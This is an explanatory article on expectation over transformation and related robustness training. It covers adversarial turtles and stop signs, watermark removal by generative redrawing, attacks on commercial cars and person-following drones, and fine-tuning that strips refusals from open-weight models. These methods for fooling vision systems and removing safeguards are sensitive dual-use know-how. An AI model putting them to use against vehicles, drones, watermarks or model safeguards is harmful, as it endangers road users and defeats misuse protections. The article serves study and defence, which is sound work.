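# Training safeguards against the specific transformations an adversary is expected to apply

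## What does it mean to train against an expected transformation?

Training against an expected transformation means training a safeguard to keep working after someone alters the thing it protects. A safeguard here is anything built into a model, a file or a detector to prevent or reveal misuse, such as a hidden mark in an AI-made image or a chatbot's trained refusal of dangerous requests. The designer guesses what changes an adversary will make, simulates them during training, and adjusts the safeguard until it usually survives them. Engineers have used the method on image watermarks, on language models that anyone can download, and on detectors of AI-written text.

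The video watermark RivaGAN illustrates both the benefits and the limits of training against expected transformations. *Robust Invisible Video Watermarking with Attention* (Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) describes how one neural network, the encoder, hides a 32-bit message in a video by shifting pixels very slightly, and another, the decoder, reads it back. During training, the video passed through simulated damage between the two networks. This included random crops that kept at least 80% of the frame, random rescaling over the same range, and an imitation of video compression. In a simplified version of the design, a decoder trained without this damage got about 59% of the bits right after cropping and compression, where guessing would give 50%. With the training it got 97%. Adding a mechanism that uses the picture's content to choose where to hide each bit raised accuracy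 on the same test to 98% without simulated damage, and above 99% with it.

In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested RivaGAN's watermark against an edit it had not been trained to survive. They marked still images and had a generative model redraw each one with nearly the same content, which removed over 99% of the marks. RivaGAN's designers had experimented with adding a third network to try to remove the mark, but they let it change each pixel by at most half a percent of the brightness range, and redrawing has no such limit. Another trained watermark, StegaStamp, was much harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to its heavier mark, which visibly blurs the image, so its resistance is weak evidence that StegaStamp's designers had foreseen more kinds of edits.

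### Some terms

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. In gradient descent, the training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

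Training against a transformation leaves most of the training loop unchanged, but at each step the program draws a transformation at random, applies it to the protected object, and measures the loss on the result. The designer chooses the transformation family, which sets what the program can draw, over what ranges and how often. RivaGAN's family consisted of mild crops, mild rescaling and compression. The procedure does not train for robustness to changes outside the family, although some may develop anyway.

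The same calculus can be used to adjust the input instead of the weights, step by step, so that the model gets it wrong. The result is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an input designed to cause a mistake while still resembling a valid input to a human. In the best-known case, a network labels a photo of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint to see. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and architecture, and black-box if the attacker can only see its outputs. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another.

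Whether a safeguard works therefore depends on which adversary one assumes. A threat model specifies that adversary's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. Zhao and colleagues assumed a fairly weak attacker who had only the watermarked images, did not know which watermarking scheme had produced them, and could not query the detector. Even so, the attacker could remove RivaGAN's watermark.

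A digital watermark hides a message about a work inside the work itself, so the message stays with the file when someone copies it without the caption. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which has marked over ten billion images and video frames. Detectors of AI-written text usually have no watermark to look for and instead score a passage on how closely its wording resembles a machine's. They can therefore check text from companies that never agreed to watermark their output, but they can also wrongly flag human writing.

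An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or try to keep certain knowledge out of it, but anyone who downloads it can train it further on new data. People use this further training, called fine-tuning, to adapt such models to ordinary jobs, but it can also undo the developer's training to refuse.

### Who optimises and who transforms

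The best-known form of this method began as a tool for attackers. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) wanted to make adversarial examples that keep working in the physical world, where a small change of angle usually makes them fail. Their algorithm, expectation over transformation (EOT), first released in 2017, optimises the average result over many randomly sampled views instead of the result on one fixed image. They used it to 3D-print a turtle with a surface pattern that causes an image classifier to label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times and "turtle" twice.

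Put next to the three kinds of safeguard, the turtle looks like this:

| Case | What must survive | Who optimises it | What transforms it | Who acts last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical adversarial objects | The model's wrong answer | The attacker | Viewpoint, light, camera noise, printing errors | Nobody with an aim: the camera takes its picture |
| Image watermarks | The hidden mark | The company that marks the images | Everyday editing, or deliberate removal such as redrawing | Whoever holds the image, though the company can still improve its decoder |
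| Open-weight safeguards | A refusal, or the absence of a dangerous ability | The model's developer | Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights | Whoever downloads the model |
| Text detectors | The detector's ability to recognise machine writing | The detector's builder | Paraphrase, by a person or by another model | The writer, until the builder retrains the detector |

The mathematics is much the same in every row, but the roles differ. With the turtle, the attacker does the optimising, and the transformations come from cameras and light, which do not adapt to defeat the attack. So if the simulated views resemble the real ones, the average over them is a fair forecast of how the attack will perform, and the 18 photographs that the classifier did not label "rifle" just reflect the attack's error rate.

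For watermarks, open-weight models and text detectors, the roles are reversed, so the defender optimises and an opponent picks the transformation. The safeguard's average performance across transformations is then a much weaker guide to how well it will hold up. Suppose a watermark survives 99 edits out of 100. People who edit their pictures at random will almost never remove it, but an opponent who finds the one edit that does can apply it to every picture. The opponent can also use an edit that isn't on the designer's list.

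Watermarks are a mixed case, because most people who crop or compress a picture don't care whether it carries a mark. Gowal and colleagues' training goal for SynthID-Image is a mark that survives *on average* over transformations that preserve the content, which suits these ordinary edits. They treat deliberate removal separately, as a worst-case problem, and call the training this would require "largely unsolved". They aim only to make such attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

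An attacker who acts last can study the finished safeguard, which is a large advantage. Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that defensive distillation, once the best defence available, was broken in less than a year. Several defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted for 2018 were broken shortly after the acceptance decisions.

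Some defenders can update their safeguards after a new attack appears. Google can update SynthID's decoder, but it cannot change the marks on images already in circulation, so a weakness in the encoder remains in every image it marked. The builder of a text detector can retrain it, but attackers can then adapt to the new version. The developer of an open-weight model is in the worst position, because they cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, and the owner of a copy can work on it for as long as they like.

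### Before 2017

Training against expected transformations is an old idea in settings without an adversary. Researchers who trained networks to read handwriting added shifted, rotated and stretched copies of each digit to the training set, because a tilted 4 is still a 4. Others deleted words or pixels at random while training a classifier, so that it would not depend too heavily on any one of them. These methods prepare a model for ordinary problems, such as varied handwriting and failing sensors, rather than for changes someone has chosen to do harm.

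Watermark designers ran into the harmful version in the 1990s. In 1997 the recording industry's international federation asked for proposals for a mark that could be hidden in music. It listed the processing that the mark had to survive, including two rounds of conversion to analogue and back, a 10% change in length, added noise and several kinds of compression. It also required that there be no other way to remove the mark without ruining the sound. An engineer can design and test for everything on the list, but it is much less clear how anyone would design for that last requirement.

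In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) found that many serious schemes for marking images survived rotation, shearing, resizing and lossy compression one at a time, but not in combination. From this finding they built a testing program, StirMark, which in its simplest form imitates the small distortions of printing a picture and scanning it. The change is practically invisible after one pass. On one image marked with a method from the company NEC, the detector's similarity score dropped from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the level at which it would report a mark. On the University of Cambridge's *StirMark* web page, the program's author reported that it could more or less reliably make the marks of every tool on hand unrecognisable.

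One natural response is to add the combinations to the list too. *Evaluation of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1999) encouraged something similar by proposing a benchmark of attacks that any marking system should survive. Designers adapted, and by 2001 some watermarks did well on StirMark, though almost all of them did poorly on a newer benchmark.

Watermarks trained to survive random edits are still harder to detect when several edits are combined. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, built a mark into an image generator, using a decoder trained on edits such as cropping and compression. They set the detection threshold to flag about one unmarked image in a billion, a rate they calculated from a formula because it is too small to measure. The decoder detected 84% of generated images after a crop that left only a tenth of the picture,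 but 65% after a crop to half the picture combined with a change of brightness and some compression.

Petitcolas and colleagues were sceptical of the general strategy, in which a designer tries "to foresee the possible transforms used by pirates" and builds in protection against each one. They devised their own attacks by taking a finished scheme and inventing a distortion to suit it, and they left open whether any marking scheme could withstand an attacker who works this way. One of their attacks did not even distort the picture. It presented a marked image on a web page as a mosaic of tiles, each too small for the detector to find a mark in, while the browser showed exactly the same pixels as before. Practice on cropped and rotated images would not obviously have prepared a designer for that. They still expected workable schemes for most realistic uses, as long as no scheme had to have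 every property on the recording industry's list at once.

The other early approach was to prepare for the most damaging transformation instead of guessing which one was likely. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, did this for classifiers that may lose some of their evidence after training. For example, a spam filter might learn that the word "hurricane" indicates spam, and then spammers stop using it. Training on random deletions was an option, but they pointed out that random deletion may be the wrong model of how evidence goes missing.

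Globerson and Roweis set the problem up as a game between two players. One chooses the filter's weights, and the other deletes up to *K* words from each message, always those whose removal hurts the filter most. The worst deletion is easy to find for a simple filter that adds up the weights of the words it sees. Let *m* be the total evidence for the right answer, and *s* the part that comes from the *K* most helpful words. An ordinary filter of this type trains on the loss max(0, 1 − *m*). Globerson and Roweis trained theirs on max(0, 1 − *m* + *s*), the loss after the second player has deleted those *K* words. The filter learns to spread its reliance over many words.

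With training sets of only 50 emails, the new filter made fewer errors than a standard one. On a collection from one author's mailbox, where the filters used 185 terms, the advantage lasted until about 20 terms were deleted. After that, neither filter did better than giving every email the more common label. The tests used stored emails, so no spammer could respond to the filter. The game also lets the opponent only delete terms. A real spammer can add innocent words or reword the message, and preparing for the worst deletion does not guarantee protection against either.

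A designer can therefore misjudge an opponent in two ways, by preparing for the average change when the opponent will choose the worst, or by preparing for the wrong set of changes. Neither mistake is necessarily fatal. A set that covers the easy and common changes may leave an adversary with only difficult ones, which is enough protection for many purposes. But it may also leave a change that is no harder than redrawing a picture, in which case the training has only redirected the attack.

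## How does expectation over transformation work?

EOT is a small change to the standard method of making an adversarial example. In the standard method, the attacker has an image *x*, access to the classifier's weights, and a wrong label *y* that they want the classifier to give. They look for an altered image *x*′ that solves this problem:

maximise log *P*(*y* | *x*′), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *ε*

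Here *P*(*y* | *x*′) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change. The limit *ε* is small enough that people still recognise the original. Every pixel must also stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. The attacker improves *x*′ by taking small gradient steps on its pixels.

An adversarial image optimised in only one exact form usually stops working when it is changed slightly. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, showed a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". At this classifier's input width of 299 pixels, that moves each edge by about 0.3 of a pixel. In labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), another picture of a cat was classified as guacamole until it was rotated slightly.

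The standard objective evaluates only *x*′ itself, not rotated or resized copies of it, so optimization can produce a pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel. Resizing or rotating the picture blends neighbouring pixels and disturbs that pattern. Some people found this fragility reassuring, and Athalye was answering a claim, made the week before, that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because their cameras see things from many distances and angles.

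### The expected objective

EOT brings the changes of view into the optimisation. The attacker chooses a family of transformations and a probability distribution *T* over them, for example rotations by a random angle of up to 22.5 degrees either way. The classifier receives only the transformed image *t*(*x*′), where *t* is a random draw from *T*. The attacker therefore maximises an average over the draws:

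maximise E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))]

The symbol E stands for that average, or expectation. Because of the logarithm, the objective favours images that work fairly well in every view. Suppose one image gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right, while another gives it 0.5 from both sides. Both have the same average probability, but the average logarithm is −1.20 for the first image and −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher. Because the objective is still an average, enough good views can outweigh a bad one.

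Athalye and colleagues also changed how they measure the size of the alteration. If *x* is the colour pattern on a turtle's shell, a change to the pattern is only visible from some angles, and a small patch may fill much of the picture in a close view. They therefore limit the average difference between what the classifier would receive with and without the attack:

E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))] < *ε*

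The distance *d* compares colours in a colour space called LAB, in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.

It is awkward to enforce a strict limit on an average like this one. In practice they subtract a penalty instead:

maximise E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

The number *λ* sets how much visible change the attacker will accept for a given gain in the wrong label's probability. Raising *λ* makes the alteration fainter, so people are less likely to notice it, but it is also less likely to work.

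### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0, and the attacker's change (*a*, *b*) adds *a* to the first and *b* to the second. The length of the change, √(*a*² + *b*²), can be at most 1. Half the time, a transformation swaps the two pixels before the classifier receives them. The score for the wrong label is the value of the first pixel the classifier receives.

An attacker who ignores the swap changes only the first pixel, choosing (1, 0), which scores 1 without the swap and 0 with it. An attacker who uses EOT maximises the average score, *a*/2 + *b*/2. Among changes of length 1, the average is highest when *a* and *b* are both about 0.707, and the score is then about 0.707 whether or not the swap happens. To score 1 in both cases, *a* and *b* must both be 1, which takes a change of length about 1.414.

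| Change | Length | Score without swap | Score with swap | Average | Score if the signs flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

So to survive the swap, the attacker has to accept a score about 30% lower or make a change about 40% larger. Both penalties grow as the family of transformations grows. With 100 pixels, and a transformation equally likely to move any of them into first place, the best change of length 1 adds 0.1 to every pixel and scores only 0.1. Scoring 1 every time would take a change of length 10.

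The last column of the table shows a transformation outside the family, which reverses the sign of both pixels. It defeats both the ordinary attack and the EOT attack, and making the change bigger lowers the score further. Adding the reversal to the family and applying it half the time does not help the attacker, because every possible change then averages exactly 0. Athalye and colleagues mention a similar limit for real images, which is that no adversarial example can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

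### Estimating the gradient

A real family contains endless combinations of angle, distance and light, so nobody can compute the average over it exactly. EOT estimates it, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))] = E[∇log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))]

At each step, the program draws some transformations at random, applies each one to the current *x*′, computes a gradient for each result, and averages the gradients. It then moves *x*′ a little in the average direction. Drawing new transformations each time prevents the image from becoming fitted to one particular set of views. A competing method of the time optimised over a fixed set of photographs, which someone had to take for each new object.

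More draws make the estimate more precise. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows that the average of *K* independent draws has a mean squared error of *V*/*K*, where *V* is the variance of the gradient from a single draw. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 0) without the swap and (0, 1) with it, so the true average is (0.5, 0.5) and *V* is 0.5. Ten draws reduce the mean squared error to 0.05. Doubling the number of draws halves this error but doubles the computation.

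These extra draws are most useful against defences that randomly alter each image before classifying it, hoping to disrupt any carefully tuned pattern. An attacker can treat that alteration as another transformation to average over, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used EOT to attack such defences. *DRIFT* (2025) tested one random defence against attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack by about 6 percentage points when the attacker could make only the faintest changes, and by about 19 points when larger changes were allowed. Most of the 6-point drop had occurred by 10 draws.

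Ye and colleagues built a defence that makes the average harder to exploit. They trained small additions to a network under random noise, and found that gradients for different noise draws then pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The defended network still lost accuracy as the attacker took more draws, but adding a filtering step limited the drop.

Even a perfect estimate of the average may not suit any individual draw very well. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared EOT's direction with the best direction for the particular random draw that the defence then used, and found an average correlation of only about 0.17.

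### Turning an object into arithmetic

To compute the gradient with respect to *x*′, the program has to differentiate through the transformation. This is easy for a flat picture, because rotating, rescaling or brightening it can be written as *t*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, where the matrix *A* moves and blends pixels and *b* adds a constant.

A solid object is harder because the attacker controls its texture (the colours on its surface), while the classifier receives a photograph. Athalye and colleagues treated the whole process of turning a texture into an image of the object as the transformation. Each *t* wraps a texture around the object's shape, which the attack never alters, and produces an image of the object in some pose and lighting.

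For a fixed pose, light and background, a simple version of this process is also linear and can be written as *Mx* + *b*. Every screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. Each row of the matrix *M* holds the weights for one screen pixel, and *b* supplies the background.

Suppose one screen pixel is 70% texture pixel A and 30% texture pixel B, and that brightening the screen pixel raises the objective at a rate of 2. The screen pixel then contributes 1.4 to the gradient for A and 0.6 to the gradient for B. The program sums these contributions over the whole screen to get the gradient for the texture. Texture on the far side of the object gets no gradient from this view, so its gradient has to come from other draws.

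This meant Athalye and colleagues did not have to differentiate through the rendering software. They modified an existing renderer to output the texture point shown at each screen pixel, and built *M* and *b* from that. Both change with the pose, so the program has to rebuild them for each new pose it samples. Because this was slow, Athalye and colleagues reused many of the views from one step to the next and added some new ones each time.

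### The experiments

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on flat images, simulated objects and two printed objects. They picked wrong labels at random and counted a success only when the classifier gave the label they had picked.

The flat-image test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and one adversarial version of each. The family of transformations combined moderate rescaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, changes of brightness, and noise. On average, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of 1,000 newly drawn transformations per image. The classifier gave the right label less than 1% of the time, compared with 70% for the original photographs under the same kinds of transformation.

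The tests on simulated objects used ten 3D models, including a barrel, a teddy bear and a taxi, with 20 wrong labels for each. The 200 resulting textures succeeded in 83.4% of sampled views on average. Their success rates also varied much more than those of the flat images, and some textures did badly.

The physical test used the printed turtle and a printed baseball designed to be misclassified as "espresso". The researchers took 100 pictures of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

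| Test | Sample | Intended wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 images, 1,000 transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Simulated objects | 200 textures, 100 views each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give an altered object the intended label, it often still gave a wrong one, in many cases a related one. After "rifle", the most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". Counting any wrong label, the classifier mislabelled the turtle in 98 photographs and the baseball in 90. The baseball received its intended label much less often than the turtle did, but two objects are too few to tell why.

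The first two rows are the cleaner evidence that EOT works as intended, since the test transformations came from the same distribution as the training ones. The printed objects are a harder test, because the effects of real light, cameras and printing did not come from the attacker's distribution.

### Choosing the family

Athalye and colleagues conclude that a larger family of transformations generally needs a larger alteration, as in the two-pixel example. An image needs less change to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Solid objects generally need more change than flat pictures. By their LAB measure, the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat images, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, so that ratio doesn't measure the effect of the family alone.

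Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives a smaller demonstration. An ordinary adversarial image of a cat loses its "guacamole" label when he rotates it by 22.5 degrees. A version he optimised over random rotations keeps the label at that angle, but he let each pixel change more in that version.

The family of transformations does not have to match reality exactly. Nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs of a plastic turtle, which would require a perfect model of light, lenses and printing, so Athalye and colleagues used a proxy distribution. They varied the pose at random and added camera noise, dimmer and brighter light, and random errors in each colour. They included the colour errors because their printer's colours were inaccurate and varied between prints. They call this a crude approximation, but it was good enough that the turtle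 was still classified as a rifle under very different lighting. The simulated backgrounds were all plain colours, yet labsix found that the printed objects also fooled the classifier in front of realistic backgrounds, such as a baseball mitt.

But a broad proxy can make the alteration larger than it needs to be. If the family includes colour errors that the printer would never make, the texture has to survive those too. Athalye and colleagues expected a better printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, to allow a fainter pattern. They also note that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. Their proxy worked because ordinary photographs happened to fall close enough to it. Later physical tests have used more demanding conditions.

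### The recipe that defenders share

Wiyatno and colleagues call EOT a "meta-optimization process", meaning that it can be added to many existing attacks. It can be added to the training of a safeguard in much the same way:

1. Choose a family of transformations.
2. At each training step, apply random draws from it to the protected object.
3. Compute how the loss depends on whatever the designer controls, differentiating through the transformation or approximating its gradient.
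4. Average over the draws, make a small adjustment, and repeat.

The designer of the printed turtle controls a texture, while the designer of a watermark controls the weights of the networks that write and read the mark. The average for a watermark therefore runs over many pictures as well as many edits.

The third step causes most of the technical trouble, but only for the parts of a system that act before the transformation. A watermark's decoder receives the picture after the edit, and a text detector receives a passage after someone has paraphrased it, so both can be trained on transformed examples in the ordinary way. A watermark's encoder acts before the edit. To improve it, the training program has to calculate how the edit would have affected a slightly different mark, and some edits make that difficult.

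JPEG compression is the standard example of a transformation that blocks the gradient. It rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to the input usually makes no difference to the output, and occasionally makes a sudden one. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined, and can't be used to improve the encoder. *Pixel Seal* (2025), a method for marking images and video, uses a common workaround called the straight-through estimator. The training program compresses the image on the way to the decoder, but passes the gradient back as if compression had left the image unchanged. This is inexact but useful, because a compressed image looks much like the original. Other designers replace the compression with a smooth, differentiable approximation. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the straight-through version is far simpler and often works as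 well or better.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the same shortcut to attack defences that clean up an image with a step that can't be differentiated. They had to keep the real step in the forward pass, because the attack became much weaker or failed completely when they used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes.

For open-weight models, the safeguard has to protect the weights themselves, and the transformation is an entire run of further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applies the method to this case by sampling simulated fine-tuning attacks, and it specifies the sets of attacks used for training and testing.

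A recent defence against cheating in video games is much closer to the printed turtle. Some players use programs that watch the screen, find opponents with an image-recognition model and aim automatically. In *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed surface patterns for in-game objects to mislead these programs. Some patterns hide real players, and others make scenery register as a player, so that a program that keeps aiming at it reveals the cheating. Wang and colleagues averaged over camera distance, angle and lighting, in a method they call "Expectation over Renderings". Their renderer was differentiable from end to end, whereas Athalye and colleagues had to build *Mx* + *b* separately for each pose. Against one cheating program, the hiding patterns worked 85% of the time and the decoys 97%.

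The makers of cheating programs could still collect the patterns and retrain their models on them, and averaging over camera angles doesn't protect the patterns against that. To counter this, Wang and colleagues generate a large pool of patterns, choose from it at random for each match, and delete the patterns from the player's computer when the match ends.

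## How well does the method carry over to the physical world?

Road signs are a harder test than the turtle because a car's camera films them at changing distances and in varying light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered stop signs so that a classifier would label them as speed limit signs. They expected simulated views alone to miss some physical effects, so they optimised the alterations over both real photographs of signs, taken at various distances, angles and light levels, and simulated crops, distortions and brightness changes. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

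The altered signs were photographed from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. A poster covering the whole sign and one set of stickers each produced the intended wrong label every time. A second set of stickers, which looked like graffiti, succeeded in two thirds of the positions. In video from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the first set of stickers worked in 84.8% of sampled frames.

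This family of transformations did not include changes in cropping. The researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the optimisation. When they used looser, partly random crops, the share of pictures given the intended wrong label fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on a second. Both classifiers still misread the sign at least 90% of the time.

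A car's camera images don't come already cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector, which searches a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects it finds and labels each one. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the pictures and videos from the stop-sign experiments. Both recognised the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that cropping tightly and then resizing had removed most of the effect of distance and angle, which would have made the original tests easier than they looked. A detector's boxes are also imprecise, so the pattern reaches the labelling step in a slightly different position each time.

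They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector this way without cropping.

Other attacks worked without altering a particular object. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google designed a conspicuous printed patch that makes a classifier report a toaster when someone puts it beside another object, such as a banana. They optimised it over many photographs and over random positions, sizes and rotations, so the attacker didn't need to know the scene in advance. But they modelled the patch as flat, which doesn't account for how clothing wrinkles as the wearer moves. In 2019 Kaidi Xu and colleagues added a model of how cloth deforms, and printed a T-shirt meant to hide its wearer from a person detector. It worked 57% of the time in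 physical tests, compared with 18% for the best earlier physical attack of this kind.

### Tests on commercial systems

All of these attackers had full access to the model they were attacking, or to one much like it. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked a production car's recognition system without knowing anything about how it worked. They used their own classifiers to design altered speed-limit signs, modelling changes of perspective, brightness and size, and then drove the car past the printed signs.

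About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. That figure includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute, but not signs that it ignored. It also overstates the method's success, because the team started with about 1,500 candidates and printed only a small selection that had already done well against a second classifier. The signs that worked did so on almost every lap, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and at different times of day. The simulated views therefore seem to have been good enough, but the team could not predict whether a given pattern would work on an unfamiliar system.

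A larger test gave much worse results for attackers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sign-hiding methods against four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. One was a later version of the stop-sign attack, adapted to detectors, and the other two were SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three and checked that the copies performed about as well as the originals, or better. They tested 30 combinations of method, stand-in model, car and sign, three times each.

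The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported on unfamiliar models. Those earlier figures also did not predict which method would do best. The adapted stop-sign attack succeeded only 18.9% of the time in its own paper but produced one of the two successes. FTE had reached 89.8% and reportedly fooled one commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

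### What the simulations left out

Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign to each car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Because one clear detection is enough to store a sign in such a car, an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that creates a false one only has to work once.

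Suppose the car gets five chances to recognise something, and the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability 0.5. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To make the car recognise a false sign, it must succeed at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since a pattern that fails at one distance may well fail at the next, but the difference between the two probabilities is still large.

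EOT optimises an average over views, and researchers had generally reported their results as averages too. Wang and colleagues measured how often each method hid a stop sign at different distances when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. They then estimated the effect of memory over a range of speeds and detection times.

| Method | Average over the last 30 m | Weakest 5 m stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
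|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted stop-sign attack | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The adapted stop-sign attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but that is little use if the car recognises the sign at 10 metres. An attacker who knew about the memory would need to improve the attack on the stretch of road where it works worst, even if its average success rate fell.

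Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed, because the only car without a memory was never fooled and the only car that missed any signs had one. The attackers also had to guess the recognition model, and Wang and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models to see how they differed from research models.

Their analysis predicts that creating false signs should be easier than hiding real ones, and later results fit. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made posters that a car would read as traffic signs but most people would not. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the design showed a real sign. Two production cars drove past each poster position ten times and detected the false sign in 97% of runs. Ma and colleagues changed the method as well as the goal, so their results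 are not cleanly comparable with those of the hiding attacks.

The new posters also carried over better to unfamiliar models. In a simulated comparison on eight detectors, SIB's false stop sign worked 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for, but only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on the others. The posters worked 82.2% of the time on their own detector and 42% to 100% of the time on the rest. SIB was evidently fitted too closely to one model, much as an ordinary adversarial image is fitted too closely to one exact position.

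A more detailed simulation can make this problem worse. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that follow a person. A patterned umbrella makes the tracking software underestimate the person's size, so the drone flies closer to compensate. The researchers modelled small errors in the umbrella's angle and changes in colour, brightness and noise. In one version, they also simulated how the pattern would look as the drone approached.

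Xie and colleagues found that the fuller simulation made a large difference when the pattern was designed with full knowledge of the tracking model. In tests where someone carried the drone by hand according to the tracker's output, the drone came within half a metre in every trial on both models, but never did when part of the simulation was left out. On models the patterns had not been designed for, the fuller simulation scored 4.0% on their measure of success and the simpler one 13.1%. They describe this as a trade-off between pulling the drone closer and working on unfamiliar models.

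Only one of the umbrellas fooled the three commercial drones, and it came from the simpler simulation. Each drone flew ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never close enough to hit. The other two drones, which are lighter and normally follow at about 2 metres, came within half a metre in six and eight flights respectively.

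Even an attack that fools the recognition software may not change what the vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still have no effect once the test included tracking, planning and control. Similarly, in driving simulator tests by Ma and colleagues, older attacks never made the car stop, mainly because it recognised the false signs too late to react. Their own poster made the car stop in all ten runs.

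Sunlight and camera noise don't adapt to an attack, so a rough model of them was often good enough in these tests too, although it had gaps. Ma and colleagues' false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night. Most of the failed attacks on commercial systems failed for other reasons. Wang and colleagues tested on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, and the hiding attacks still failed in 28 of 30 combinations. A car's recognition model and memory don't adapt to a poster either, at least until the manufacturer updates them, but an attacker can photograph a sign in different light far more easily than they can find out how a closed commercial system works.

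### Training the recogniser instead

A defender can use the same method by training the recognition model on pictures that a simulated attacker has altered. In 2019 Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik did this with small rectangles. For each training picture, the simulated attacker searched for a damaging place to put a rectangle and then optimised the pattern inside it. The choice of place matters because a real attacker would not put a sticker on at random.

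Classifiers trained against rectangular patches resisted stop-sign stickers and patterned eyeglass frames much better than classifiers trained against faint changes to the whole image. The stickers and frames are not single rectangles, so the defence carried over to attacks of a different shape. However, any defence of this kind has to assume that the patch is fairly small, because a patch that completely covers a sign leaves nothing to recognise.

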